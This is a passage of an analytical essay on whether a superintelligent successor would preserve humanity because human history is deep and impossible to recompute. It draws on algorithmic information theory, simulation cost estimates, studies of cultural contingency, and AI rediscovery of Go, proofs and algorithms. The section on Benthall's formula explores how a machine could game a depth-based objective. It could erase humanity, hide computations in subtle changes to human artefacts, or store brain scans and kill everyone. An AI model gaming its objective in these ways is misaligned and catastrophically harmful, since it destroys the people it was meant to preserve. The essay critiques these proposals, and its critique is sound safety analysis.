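Irrecoverable things are very common. Nobody has the information needed to recover the order of the cards in yesterday's poker games or the exact pattern of clouds on Jupiter this morning. If a successor had reason to preserve anything unique and unpredictable, that would include every arrangement of gas on Jupiter. It couldn't preserve them all, because each arrangement has to disappear for the next one to form. Even clearing the Earth would create something unique, since no other pattern of rubble would be exactly the same.

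The commenter who raised the digits of pi against Dekan made a similar objection about computing time. Wolfram's principle doesn't help the defender either, since it leaves human history distinguished only by its specific details, and Jupiter's clouds have specific details too.

The best reply is that human history is deep, not merely random. Delahaye and Vidal call the information in a series of coin flips "totally useless", because a program that needs a random string could use a different one just as well. A library, by contrast, has a huge computational content because many brains worked to write its books, so they suggest that burning it is unethical. In their account, depth builds up only in systems that store earlier results. Hydrogen atoms are all alike and keep no trace of their past, but DNA, nervous systems, language and writing store results that later processes can build on.

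This reply deals with the coin flips and probably with Jupiter's clouds. Bennett observes that the sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but that hot, turbulent gas soon erases nearly every trace of where past sunspots were. Jupiter's weather is turbulent too, so its present state probably contains little evidence of its particular past. A process can be irreducible and still produce shallow results if it keeps destroying the evidence of what it has done.

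Depth doesn't rule out pi, however. Bennett's 1988 abstract, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reproduces, mentions the digits of pi alongside the human body as objects with evidence of a nontrivial history. A million digits are not very deep, since a laptop can compute them in a second. But a successor that wanted deeper objects could run Rule 30 or some other long calculation. The slow growth law means this would take time, which the successor would have in plenty, so humanity would not be a scarce source of depth.

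It is also unclear how much of the Earth's logical depth is specifically human. Bennett notes that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the long history of life. A freezer full of bacteria might therefore preserve the results of billions of years of evolution, while written culture covers only the last few thousand years. A year of human thought may involve more relevant computation than a year of bacterial evolution, but nobody has measured either, so the bacteria could contain more depth than human culture does.

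Some valuable parts of culture may not be deep. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) argues that a highly organised object can have low depth if its organisation lies mainly in its Kolmogorov complexity. A country's place names might be an example. People could have chosen them quickly, but someone who lost the list could not work out what they had been.

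Depth is also a poor guide to whether people should stay alive. Delahaye and Vidal say that a living body and a dead one have almost the same depth at the moment of death, because they have the same history. They suggest that other measures, such as flows of energy or information, might capture the difference.

### Benthall's formula

Total depth can't distinguish human history from another equally deep history. A measure that distinguishes them has to refer to human history itself, as relative depth does. Let *h* be a complete description of humanity up to now and *u* a description of the universe at some future time. D(*u*) is the depth of that future, and D(*u*/*h*) is the time needed to compute it from a near-shortest program that is given *h*.

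The LessWrong user sbenthall, evidently Sebastian Benthall of Berkeley's School of Information, based a proposal on this idea after hearing the philosopher Nick Bostrom speak in Berkeley about his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, he asked what goal one could give an all-powerful machine to keep it from ending human history. His proposal would give the AI the motive that Dekan has to assume, but he did not predict that an AI would come to value history by itself. Benthall's later paper *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) rejects Bostrom's scenario of an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

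Benthall first proposed that the machine maximise D(*u*/*h*)/D(*u*). He wanted a future with a lot of interesting computation, and he divided by total depth to penalise computation that had nothing to do with humanity. He changed the formula twice during the discussion.

Suppose that human history has a depth of 100 in some unit, and compare two futures with a total depth of 150. One continues human history, so having *h* already saves 100 units of work and leaves 50. The other erases humanity and runs unrelated computations, so having *h* saves nothing. If we treat depths as if they simply added up, as Benthall did for the sake of intuition, the formulas give these scores:

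| Formula to maximise | Future that continues history | Future that erases it |
|---|---|---|
| D(*u*/*h*)/D(*u*) | 50/150 = 0.33 | 150/150 = 1 |
| (D(*h*) + D(*u*/*h*))/D(*u*) | 150/150 = 1 | 250/150 = 1.67 |
| D(*u*) − D(*u*/*h*) | 150 − 50 = 100 | 150 − 150 = 0 |

The first two formulas reward the machine for erasing humanity. Benthall wanted D(*u*/*h*) to be large, but a future that builds on human history is easier to compute from *h*, which makes D(*u*/*h*) smaller.

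The commenter Manfred objected to Benthall's view by imagining a machine that used people as the parts of a giant computer, each following instructions without knowing what they were for. Benthall replied that such a computer would score badly, because the depth of its results would not come from anything human about the people in it. He contrasted it with a world in which everyone made ever more elaborate art about the human condition. Manfred saw no reason why the two worlds should differ in depth at the level of fundamental physics, since both are planets full of busy people.

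Manfred's other objection was that deep messages can be hidden. Suppose Alice and Bob are spies on opposite sides, and Alice shares a long random string with her homeland. She takes a deep message and flips each bit where the string has a 1. The result looks like noise to Bob, and so is shallow, but anyone with the string can recover the deep message. A machine could treat human history as the shared string and hide the results of long computations in tiny changes to human artefacts. These changes would add much to D(*u*/*h*) but very little to D(*u*).

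Bennett's essay confirms that this is possible in principle. He notes that two shallow objects can be deep relative to each other, such as a random string and the same string combined with a deep one. Benthall had thought his ratio always lay between 0 and 1, but in such a case it can be far above 1. Benthall answered Manfred that human history is deep, unlike the spies' random string. But a full record of human history would surely also contain long random stretches, and the machine would need only those.

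By then Benthall had moved to the second formula. He now agreed there was "something seriously wrong with the formulas I've proposed" and suggested maximising D(*u*) − D(*u*/*h*), which he described as "like the opposite" of his original idea.

He defended this third version in a follow-up post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*. It ranks the two futures in the table correctly, but one commenter thought the machine could satisfy it by repeatedly scrambling *h* with a hash function and filling the universe with the output. A hash function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, so someone who had *h* could compute this universe much more easily than someone who didn't, although it would use nothing interesting from human history. Benthall was not convinced, and replied that the objection depended on whether the scrambled output was algorithmically random, and that copying one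 output everywhere would limit the depth of the universe. Nobody in the thread proved whether the objection was right.

Another commenter, Randaly, pointed out that the proposal depended almost entirely on *h*. Once somebody had specified a description of humanity, they could simply tell the machine not to let humanity cease to exist. Benthall answered that he didn't know how to define what was essential about humanity, and hoped to avoid the problem by including everything that might be relevant.

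The third formula also doesn't distinguish an archive from a living culture. By Benthall's rule of thumb, having *h* can save at most about D(*h*) units of work, so in the example no future can score much above 100. A universe containing only a stored copy of *h* would also score about 100, because it is as deep as human history and almost trivial to compute from *h*. The commenter passive_fist raised a similar case in the first thread, asking why the machine couldn't scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a secure facility and kill every living person. Benthall said starting again without using what humanity had already computed would score badly. But he compared using the scans to protect humanity from disaster until some later time to freezing the sick until a cure is found, and thought it would still count as maintaining human existence.

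## Whether human history could be computed again

A successor would need enough computing power and the right inputs to compute human history again. Estimates of the computing power vary enormously with the level of detail, and by the lowest estimates, a rerun would use almost none of a superintelligence's computing power.

### The cost of a rerun

The best-known estimate comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, who asked whether an advanced civilisation could afford to simulate the minds of all its ancestors. He multiplied four numbers:

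- 100 billion people who have ever lived
- 50 years of life per person
- 30 million seconds in a year
- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second to simulate one brain

The low figure for the brain comes from scaling up a well-understood circuit in the retina, and the high one from the number of synapses and how often they fire. The first three numbers multiply to 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life, so the total is between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. Bostrom's paper gives 10³³ to 10³⁶, about a tenth of what his factors imply. Bostrom also cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Such a machine would perform even the larger number of operations in 15 microseconds.

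Higher estimates for the brain don't change this much. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) gives estimates of up to 10²⁰ operations per second for one mind, which would raise the time to 15 milliseconds. The size of the computer matters more. Bostrom mentions a design for a machine the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ operations per second. That machine would need between half a million and half a billion years to compute human history.

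None of this contradicts P1 or P2, because the simulation takes no shortcuts and repeats all the work that human brains did.

The estimate assumes that neuron-level detail is enough to simulate a brain and that simulating the rest of the world takes little extra computation. Bostrom would leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form and generate microscopic detail whenever somebody looked through a microscope. If a simulated person noticed something wrong, the operators could edit that person's brain or rerun the simulation from a few seconds earlier to avoid the problem.

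Computing human history again in full physical detail is not feasible. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated what it would take to simulate the Earth down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ centimetres. Describing the planet at a single moment would take about 10⁷⁵ bits. Encoding them would use roughly as much energy as converting the entire mass of a globular cluster, several hundred thousand suns, into energy would release. Each further step of the simulation would use about as much again. Vazza also considered a coarser simulation, just detailed enough to agree with observations of neutrinos passing through the Earth. This would need about 10⁵¹ bits, over 10,000 times the memory in one estimate for a realistic computer the size of Jupiter.

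In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom replies that such calculations miss the point, because a simulation only has to look real to the people inside it. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay defending Bostrom, reports Vazza's answer that once some of those people did physics experiments, keeping everyone's experiences consistent would soon become as demanding as simulating the planet. The essay objects that Vazza gives no argument for this. The dispute hardly matters for most of the past, when nobody had instruments like neutrino detectors.

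Bostrom's reply concedes that his estimate of the computation required covers only a history that would convince its inhabitants. Nothing in the procedure makes that history match ours, which a successor would need in order to recover human culture. A simulated Elizabethan London could have theatres, plague and a popular playwright without a line of Shakespeare. Inventing details and editing memories would make the simulation more convincing without bringing it closer to what happened.

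A neuron-level simulation would reproduce our own history only if the successor supplied every influence on events that the simulation leaves out, such as the weather on a particular day or a neuron that happened to fire. Supplying these inputs might add little computation, but the successor would have to know them.

### The missing inputs

Small errors in the inputs would grow. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated this growth for colliding balls. If *r* is the radius of a ball and *l* is the distance it travels between collisions, each collision multiplies the uncertainty in its path by about 1 + 2*l*/*r*. For billiard balls with a radius of 2.9 centimetres that travel a metre between collisions, the factor is about 70. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, much less than the width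 of a proton. After eight collisions, this uncertainty has grown by a factor of 70⁸, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, to roughly the radius of a ball. Even a perfect measurement at the start would then not be enough to predict which ball takes part in the next collision.

Quantum uncertainty limits prediction more fundamentally than the outside influences in the billiards example in *AI Needs Us?*, such as the gravity of a bystander. An agent could in principle measure the bystander and allow for the effect, but no measurement can remove quantum uncertainty.

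Albrecht and Phillips calculate that in air and water, quantum uncertainty dominates before a molecule has completed a single collision. They argue that this uncertainty can affect everyday events such as a coin toss. Random jostling by water molecules affects how many channels are open in a nerve cell, which makes the timing of a nerve signal uncertain by about a millisecond. A coin tossed by hand makes about half a turn in that time, enough to determine whether it lands heads or tails. They acknowledge that their model of the toss is incomplete and present it as a plausibility argument.

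If they are right, a successor that knew the exact state of the Earth in 10,000 BC still couldn't compute what followed. It could only calculate probabilities for an immense number of histories, including ours. To identify ours, it would also need a record of how the chance events turned out, and nobody kept one. It is less certain that the noise in brains has a quantum origin, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch has said that nobody knows to what extent it does. If the noise is classical, knowing the exact starting state might be enough, but nobody recorded it.

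The missing information needn't be large by a superintelligence's standards. Suppose, for illustration, that each person's brain received one unrecorded random bit per second. Over 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life, that comes to about 19 exabytes, which would fit in a large data centre. Without a record of those bits, however, there are 2 to the power of 1.5 × 10²⁰ candidate histories, and a machine that could run one in 15 microseconds would make no noticeable progress through them.

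A superintelligence might instead try to work backwards from the present. The laws of physics may preserve information about the past in principle, but much of it has left the Earth as light and heat, and nothing can catch up with light that left in 1600. The information still here fades quickly, as weather research shows. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences in the atmosphere, so running the equations backwards magnifies every tiny error until the calculation breaks down.

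Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained one neural network to predict the next day's weather and another, with the same design and data, to work out the previous day's. The second network, applied repeatedly to its own output, recovered large-scale pressure patterns up to 6.5 days into the past, while the forecasting network stayed accurate up to 9.1 days into the future.

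Even those 6.5 days depend on coarse-graining. In a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, could predict the past fairly well. Networks trained on every variable at every time step diverged, much as the equations do. So a successor could sometimes reconstruct the broad pattern of last week's weather, but not the gust that blew a letter out of somebody's hand.

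Later records, however, can greatly improve an estimate of an earlier state. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, started forecasts from the best available estimate of the atmosphere on various days in 2020. They compared each forecast with what happened next, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. Forecasts from the adjusted states kept some predictive skill for 33 days, more than twice the usual limit of about two weeks. This suggests that a detailed record of later events can reveal features of an earlier state that nobody measured accurately.

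Doing this for human history would be much harder. The weather records that Vonich and Hakim fitted contained about 60 times as many numbers as the starting state they were adjusting, whereas a successor would have to infer the thoughts of medieval villagers from a tax roll and some pottery. Their model also used a coarse grid, with squares about 100 kilometres across at the equator. When they gave the adjusted states to a different weather model, the error fell by at most 21%, compared with 86% at ten days in the original model. Part of the adjustment had therefore compensated for the first model's faults. A successor that fitted a simulated past to surviving documents could similarly match every document and still be wrong about what they don't record.

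### Whether a living brain could be copied

A successor could try to scan people who are alive now before doing anything irreversible. But according to quantum mechanics, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem), and measuring one generally destroys it. In his talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson leaves open whether this matters for people. Brains might have a "clean digital abstraction layer", in which neurons either fire or don't and the quantum level below is irrelevant noise. The information in that layer would be classical, so a machine could copy it like any other data. But if a new instance of a particular person had to be accurate down to the molecules, making one would be impossible.

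Aaronson regards this as an open scientific question. His earlier essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes how one photon might shift a few molecules near an ion channel, make a neuron fire and eventually change a decision. He thinks it matters a great deal whether this would take seconds, hours or days, which nobody knew when he wrote the essay. He also distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass for human. The no-cloning theorem is an obstacle only to the first, but a successor would need the first to preserve a specific person's memories and way of thinking exactly.

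Ordinary quantum randomness has known probabilities, so a successor could at least simulate many histories and get each kind of outcome about as often as it should. Aaronson also considers a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which some decisions might depend on quantum states that have been unknown since the Big Bang, and nobody could calculate even the probabilities. Radiation left over from the early universe could possibly carry these states, though he points out that a person deep in a mine would be shielded from it. He says he is sceptical of the idea. If it were true, a successor couldn't even sample correctly from humanity's possible histories.

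For the dead, it makes no difference which view of the brain is right, because nobody copied their brains. This is true of Shakespeare even if his brain had a clean digital layer.

The claim that nobody could recover our particular past is very well supported, mainly because the inputs are missing. Irreducibility adds little to that support, though it does make guessing harder, because the successor would have to run each candidate history in full before comparing it with the surviving evidence. The comparison can only be as good as that evidence. As one commenter on *AI Needs Us?* pointed out, a simulation can't be verified without the original.

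Inputs were also being lost before any AI existed. Almost all the conversations people have ever had are already beyond recovery, and sparing humanity would not change that. A successor could preserve or destroy only what still survives in records, objects and living memory.

### What might turn out differently

A successor that couldn't recover our history might still get some of its results from a different history. That depends on how much of culture is contingent, meaning it would probably differ if history ran again, and how much is convergent, meaning it would probably recur. Nobody can rerun history, but in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used a website to do something similar.

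In two experiments, the researchers offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They used a song's popularity among participants who saw no counts as a measure of its quality.

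The same songs ended up with different rankings in different worlds. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, was 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers strengthened the social signal by listing songs in order of popularity, the results became more unequal and less predictable.

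This is good evidence that fame is partly accidental, since the worlds began identically and people were assigned to them at random. It probably understates the effect, because the researchers expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. The experiment shows that a rerun might have made a different band famous, but since every world had the same 48 songs, it can't show whether any of those songs would have existed. A rerun from the distant past would also have to produce the musicians.

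Individual lives are also hard to predict, even from a lot of data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams up to 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They were given these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half.

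On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This suggests that most teams had found the signal in the data, and that the information needed to predict better was missing from it.

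In a 2024 follow-up, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They attributed part of the error to things the study had not measured, had measured badly, or could not have measured because they happened later. Statisticians call this part "irreducible error", which is unrelated to computational irreducibility. More computing power would not reduce it, but better inputs might.

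More recent work with language models supports the idea that inputs matter. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the person repeated them two weeks later. The two results aren't directly comparable, because current opinions are easier to predict than a life six years ahead, but a two-hour interview still captured much of what the survey asked about. A successor could do this with anyone it could talk to, but it would have far less information about a peasant who died in 1350.

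None of these studies directly shows that history is contingent, since a life could be fully determined by facts that no survey recorded. But an agent without those facts still couldn't work out which life somebody lived.

### What would probably recur

The classic evidence for convergence is that people often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and four astronomers observed sunspots in about 1611. The sociologist Robert Merton reported in 1961 that he and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more. He argued that simultaneous discovery is the norm in science, and that many discoveries seem to have had a single discoverer only because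 rivals gave up once they saw the result in print.

These lists have a weakness as evidence about a rerun of history. Newton and Leibniz had read many of the same books, so their agreement shows that calculus was likely given the mathematics of seventeenth-century Europe. It is much weaker evidence about whether a world that diverged in 10,000 BC would have had such a Europe. We also can't use a list of successes to work out how many discoveries nobody else was close to making.

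A discovery made again may take a different form. Newton wrote his version of calculus with dots over letters, while Leibniz invented the *d* and the long *S* that students still use. Aaronson makes the same point about Einstein, whom he describes as the first person able and lucky enough to fill the "relativity niche". He thinks somebody else would have found relativity later, but without the thought experiments about trains and falling lifts. He suggests that Shakespeare may also have filled a niche, one that opened with the first professional theatres. If so, without him another playwright would have given English drama different habits, and people would now judge plays by that playwright's standards.

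The largest study of whole societies is by Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018), who used Seshat, a historical databank compiled with the help of historians and archaeologists. They collected 51 variables on 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years and combined them into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, infrastructure, writing and money. The nine measures rose and fell together so closely that a single score captured about three-quarters of the variation between societies. The researchers concluded that social complexity developed in similar ways in different parts of the world.

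Critics have questioned both the score and the data. Shin and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the databank and found a pattern not visible in a single score. Societies tended to grow to a threshold size, then improved their ways of handling information, such as writing and money, and only then grew much larger. Because this pattern also recurs across societies, it complicates the finding more than it weakens the case for convergence.

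Missing data is a more serious problem. In 2019 members of the Seshat project used the databank to argue in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods came after the rise of complex societies. Beheim and colleagues showed that the result depended on treating missing evidence of such gods as evidence that people didn't believe in them, and the team retracted the paper in 2021. The 2018 study filled gaps with statistical estimates instead, so the retraction doesn't refute it. But early societies left few records, so any conclusion about them depends partly on how researchers handle the gaps.

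Some of the nine measures can also be expected to go together, because a state with millions of subjects can hardly function without several levels of officials. Many of the 30 regions traded with, copied or conquered one another, so their histories were not independent.

The Americas are the closest approximation to a second run of human history. Their inhabitants had almost no contact with Eurasia for more than 10,000 years and independently developed farming, cities, kings, taxes, calendars and, in Mesoamerica, writing. This is strong evidence that such things tend to recur among humans in suitable climates. But much can also vary. The Inca governed an empire of millions using knotted cords instead of written documents, and no American society used wheeled vehicles for transport. Two cases are a very small sample, though, and both began with the same species, which already had language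 and fire.

### Patterns, works, languages and people

For some results, convergence weakens P2's claim that nobody could obtain them with fewer resources than history used. A successor that lost every mathematics book could derive calculus from a few definitions, without simulating Newton or the history that produced him. The same is true of anything else it could find by reasoning or experiment, such as the structure of DNA or how to make steel. General facts about human societies are an intermediate case. A successor might learn from rough simulations that large states need officials, but it would need real evidence about humans to know whether its simulations were reliable.

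P2 looks much stronger for particular works. Two people can make the same discovery because what they discover exists independently of them, but *Hamlet* wasn't there to be discovered. Another writer could have used the earlier versions of its plot, but its roughly 30,000 words depended on Shakespeare's choices on many particular days and on the company of actors he happened to be writing for.

Every known human society has a language, and children will create one if they have to. After schools for deaf children opened in Nicaragua in the late 1970s, pupils who had no common language developed a new sign language within a few years. A rerun of history with human beings in it would therefore almost certainly contain languages, with ways to ask questions and talk about the past. But there is no reason to expect it to contain Nicaraguan Sign Language or English, because the link between a word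 and its meaning is mostly arbitrary, and nobody could work out from general principles that English speakers call a dog a "dog".

Individual people are probably the most contingent result of history. Which of many millions of sperm fertilises an egg can depend on a delay of seconds, so almost any disturbance that spread through a population would soon lead to different children, who would in turn meet and marry different people. A rerun that went slightly wrong in the year 1000 might still have parliaments, printing and steam engines by 2000, but it would be extremely unlikely to include anyone who has actually lived in the past few centuries.

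## Whether equivalent works could be produced without the original history

A successor that lost every copy of *Hamlet* couldn't recover the play by rerunning history, but the loss would matter to it only if it needed *Hamlet* in particular. If it just wanted a good tragedy about revenge, another play might do. This bears on P3, the premise that nothing else available to a superintelligence would serve it as well as the results of human history.

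Whether one object can substitute for another depends on the purpose. Let *V* measure how well an object serves a given purpose. Then *y* is a substitute for *x* if *V*(*y*) is at least as great as *V*(*x*). If producing *y* takes resources *S*, a successor with that purpose has no reason to use more than *S* to keep *x*. Keeping the results is therefore worthwhile for that purpose only if the resources it takes, *K*, are less than both *S* and the resources needed for a rerun, *R*. Irreducibility puts a lower limit on *R* but not on *S*.

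For example, a programmer who needs a thousand random-looking bits to test software could take them from Rule 30's centre column, but coin flips would work just as well and require no computation. Someone trying to win one of Wolfram's prizes, however, needs the column itself. The column is equally hard to compute in both cases, but that difficulty doesn't matter to the programmer.

Results of human history also have some purposes for which a substitute would do and others for which it wouldn't:

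| Result | A substitute could serve to | Only the original could serve to |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Support further mathematics | Show how its discoverer thought |
| A technique, such as steelmaking | Make steel | Show how the smiths of a particular town worked |
| A song | Soothe a baby | Show what a particular crowd sang at a funeral |
| A moral practice, such as the abolition of slavery | Supply a rule against owning people | Show how a society with slaves came to give them up |
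| A witness's diary | Give a reader the feel of the time | Show what the witness saw |

Theorems seem replaceable in a way that diaries don't, because people usually want a theorem to use it and a diary to learn what happened. The opposite can be true when someone has an unusual purpose. A historian of mathematics may need the discoverer's own notebook, while a film director looking for atmosphere may be happy with an invented diary.

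### Games learned from the rules alone

Go players have studied their game for more than two thousand years. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that used none of what those players had learned. It started with the rules and random moves. After playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

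During training, AlphaGo Zero found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play. Later it preferred others, including variations unknown to human players. It was slow to master ladders, a way of chasing stones that beginners learn in their first lessons. So it rediscovered a good deal of human Go, though in a different order.

Silver's team also trained a network to imitate human experts. This network was better at predicting what an expert would play, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. The program didn't need the human record to win at Go, but the record was a better guide to how humans play than anything the program could work out from the rules.

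Thomas McGrath and colleagues made a similar comparison for chess in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), studying a program that learned by the same method. In the earliest recorded human games, nearly everybody opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular over the following centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down to a few that strong human players also favour. Even with identical rules and an identical goal, the result varied a little between training runs. Against the Ruy Lopez, a very old opening, AlphaZero came to favour the reply known as the Berlin Defence in one run and a pawn move on the edge of the board in another.

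Games like Go are the best cases for regeneration. The rules are exact, nobody can dispute who won, and a program can easily practise millions of times. Few other parts of culture have all three features. But AlphaGo Zero still needed somebody to give it the rules. They fit on a page, but people invented them, and there is no reason to think a system without them would have come up with Go.

### Proofs, and the choice of what to prove

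Mathematics is like Go in that a proof is correct or incorrect whoever wrote it. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, as Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reported in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese science newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's. The result didn't depend on the mathematicians who might otherwise have found it.

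The disproof did need the work of earlier mathematicians. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, regards it as a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But he points out that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The same is presumably true of the proofs about matrix multiplication and VP ≠ VNP that followed in the autumn. These results are strong evidence that a successor could continue mathematics without mathematicians, but much weaker evidence that it could have started without them.

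Some mathematical results can be found without drawing on the existing literature. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram recalls looking for the simplest axiom from which all of basic logic follows. The simplest one known used nine logical operations, but in 2000 his systematic computer search found one with six. He writes that he could never have constructed it himself.

Nearly all the theorems produced by going through every possibility are of no interest to anyone. But Wolfram found a pattern in which theorems of basic logic people consider interesting. If the theorems are listed from the simplest upwards, most can be derived from earlier ones in the list, and the few that can't are almost exactly the ones that textbooks name. A successor that had never seen a logic textbook could therefore make a good guess at which theorems it contained.

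Wolfram doubts that this extends very far. He holds that there is no abstract notion of what is interesting, and that a civilisation's choices make things interesting. If he is right, a successor could regenerate any theorem it had a use for, but it couldn't work out which ones humans had cared about. Only a successor that wanted to understand human mathematicians would miss that information.

### Forecasts without a full simulation

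A conventional weather model solves physical equations in steps of a few minutes. GraphCast, a neural network that Rémi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, works in six-hour steps. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip and was more accurate than the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures they tested. The company's hurricane model, which appeared in *Nature* in August 2026, also forecasts well without simulating every step.

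This is compatible with irreducibility because a forecast, like other forms of coarse-graining, leaves out most of the detail and is only approximately right. Wolfram tested how well a neural network could predict a cellular automaton. He trained it on 32 million examples, each showing how a row of 64 cells developed, and then had it continue new patterns. The network was usually right where the pattern was simple, but in complicated parts it was often roughly right and wrong about the details. After a small error, its later predictions got worse.

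A successor that was content with a coarse description of human society could perhaps use a learned model too, but that model would depend on records of actual humans. The weather model GraphCast similarly learned from about four decades of records, which existed because the atmosphere had already gone through those decades and people had measured it. This supports keeping an archive, at least until the model has learned what it can.

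A model that forecasts well may be useless for explanation. Zhang describes an experiment in which Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but didn't find the law of gravity. Instead, it produced a different wrong law for each system.

### Models that know only the past

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would test whether a model could reach a famous result without its discoverer. Several groups have trained models on old texts, but nobody has run the test with a model anywhere near as capable as today's best.

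The closest attempt is by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. According to Zhang, Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and gave it observations that had puzzled physicists of the time. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla even supplied the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

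Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. They raise Hassabis's question but don't report testing it. They showed the model a few programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, and had it write others. The programs it got right were all very simple. In the best example, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. It wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggested to Levine and colleagues that it had some grasp of inverse functions.

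It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of the training data. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War from later text that its filters missed. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several such models with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Their answers were generally consistent with their cut-off dates, but the test can't rule out leaks. If one of these models did produce general relativity, researchers would first need to check whether its training data included the theory.

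In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided the cost of training a new model by retraining three small existing ones until they could no longer readily recall a classic algorithm. They then gave the models a programming problem that required it. They did this for 20 algorithms, with 128 attempts at each level of help. Without hints, the models never recovered 9 of the 20. The best model reinvented Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network in 88% of attempts. None reinvented Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which uses seven multiplications where the obvious method uses eight. When the researchers explained the methods step by step, two of the three models recovered all 20 at least once.

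Inventing these algorithms for the first time was harder than reinventing them in this test. The problem specified how efficient the answer had to be, and the model retained the rest of computer science, including later work that builds on the missing algorithm. Some information about the algorithm itself may also have remained. But the largest of the three models had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so their failures are weak evidence about a superintelligence. OpenAI's matrix algorithm of October 2026 goes far beyond Strassen's, but the model that found it was much stronger than these three and its training data presumably included his algorithm.

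So strong models with the literature make discoveries, and weak models without it often can't repeat old discoveries. A strong model without the literature, the combination that matters most for P3, remains untested. Such a test may be difficult because today's models need so much text. Levine and colleagues estimate that the surviving writing from before 1931 would be enough to train a model about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT.

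*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. If that holds for stronger systems, a superintelligence that kept only the best-known parts of the human record might lose some of its ability to make new discoveries.

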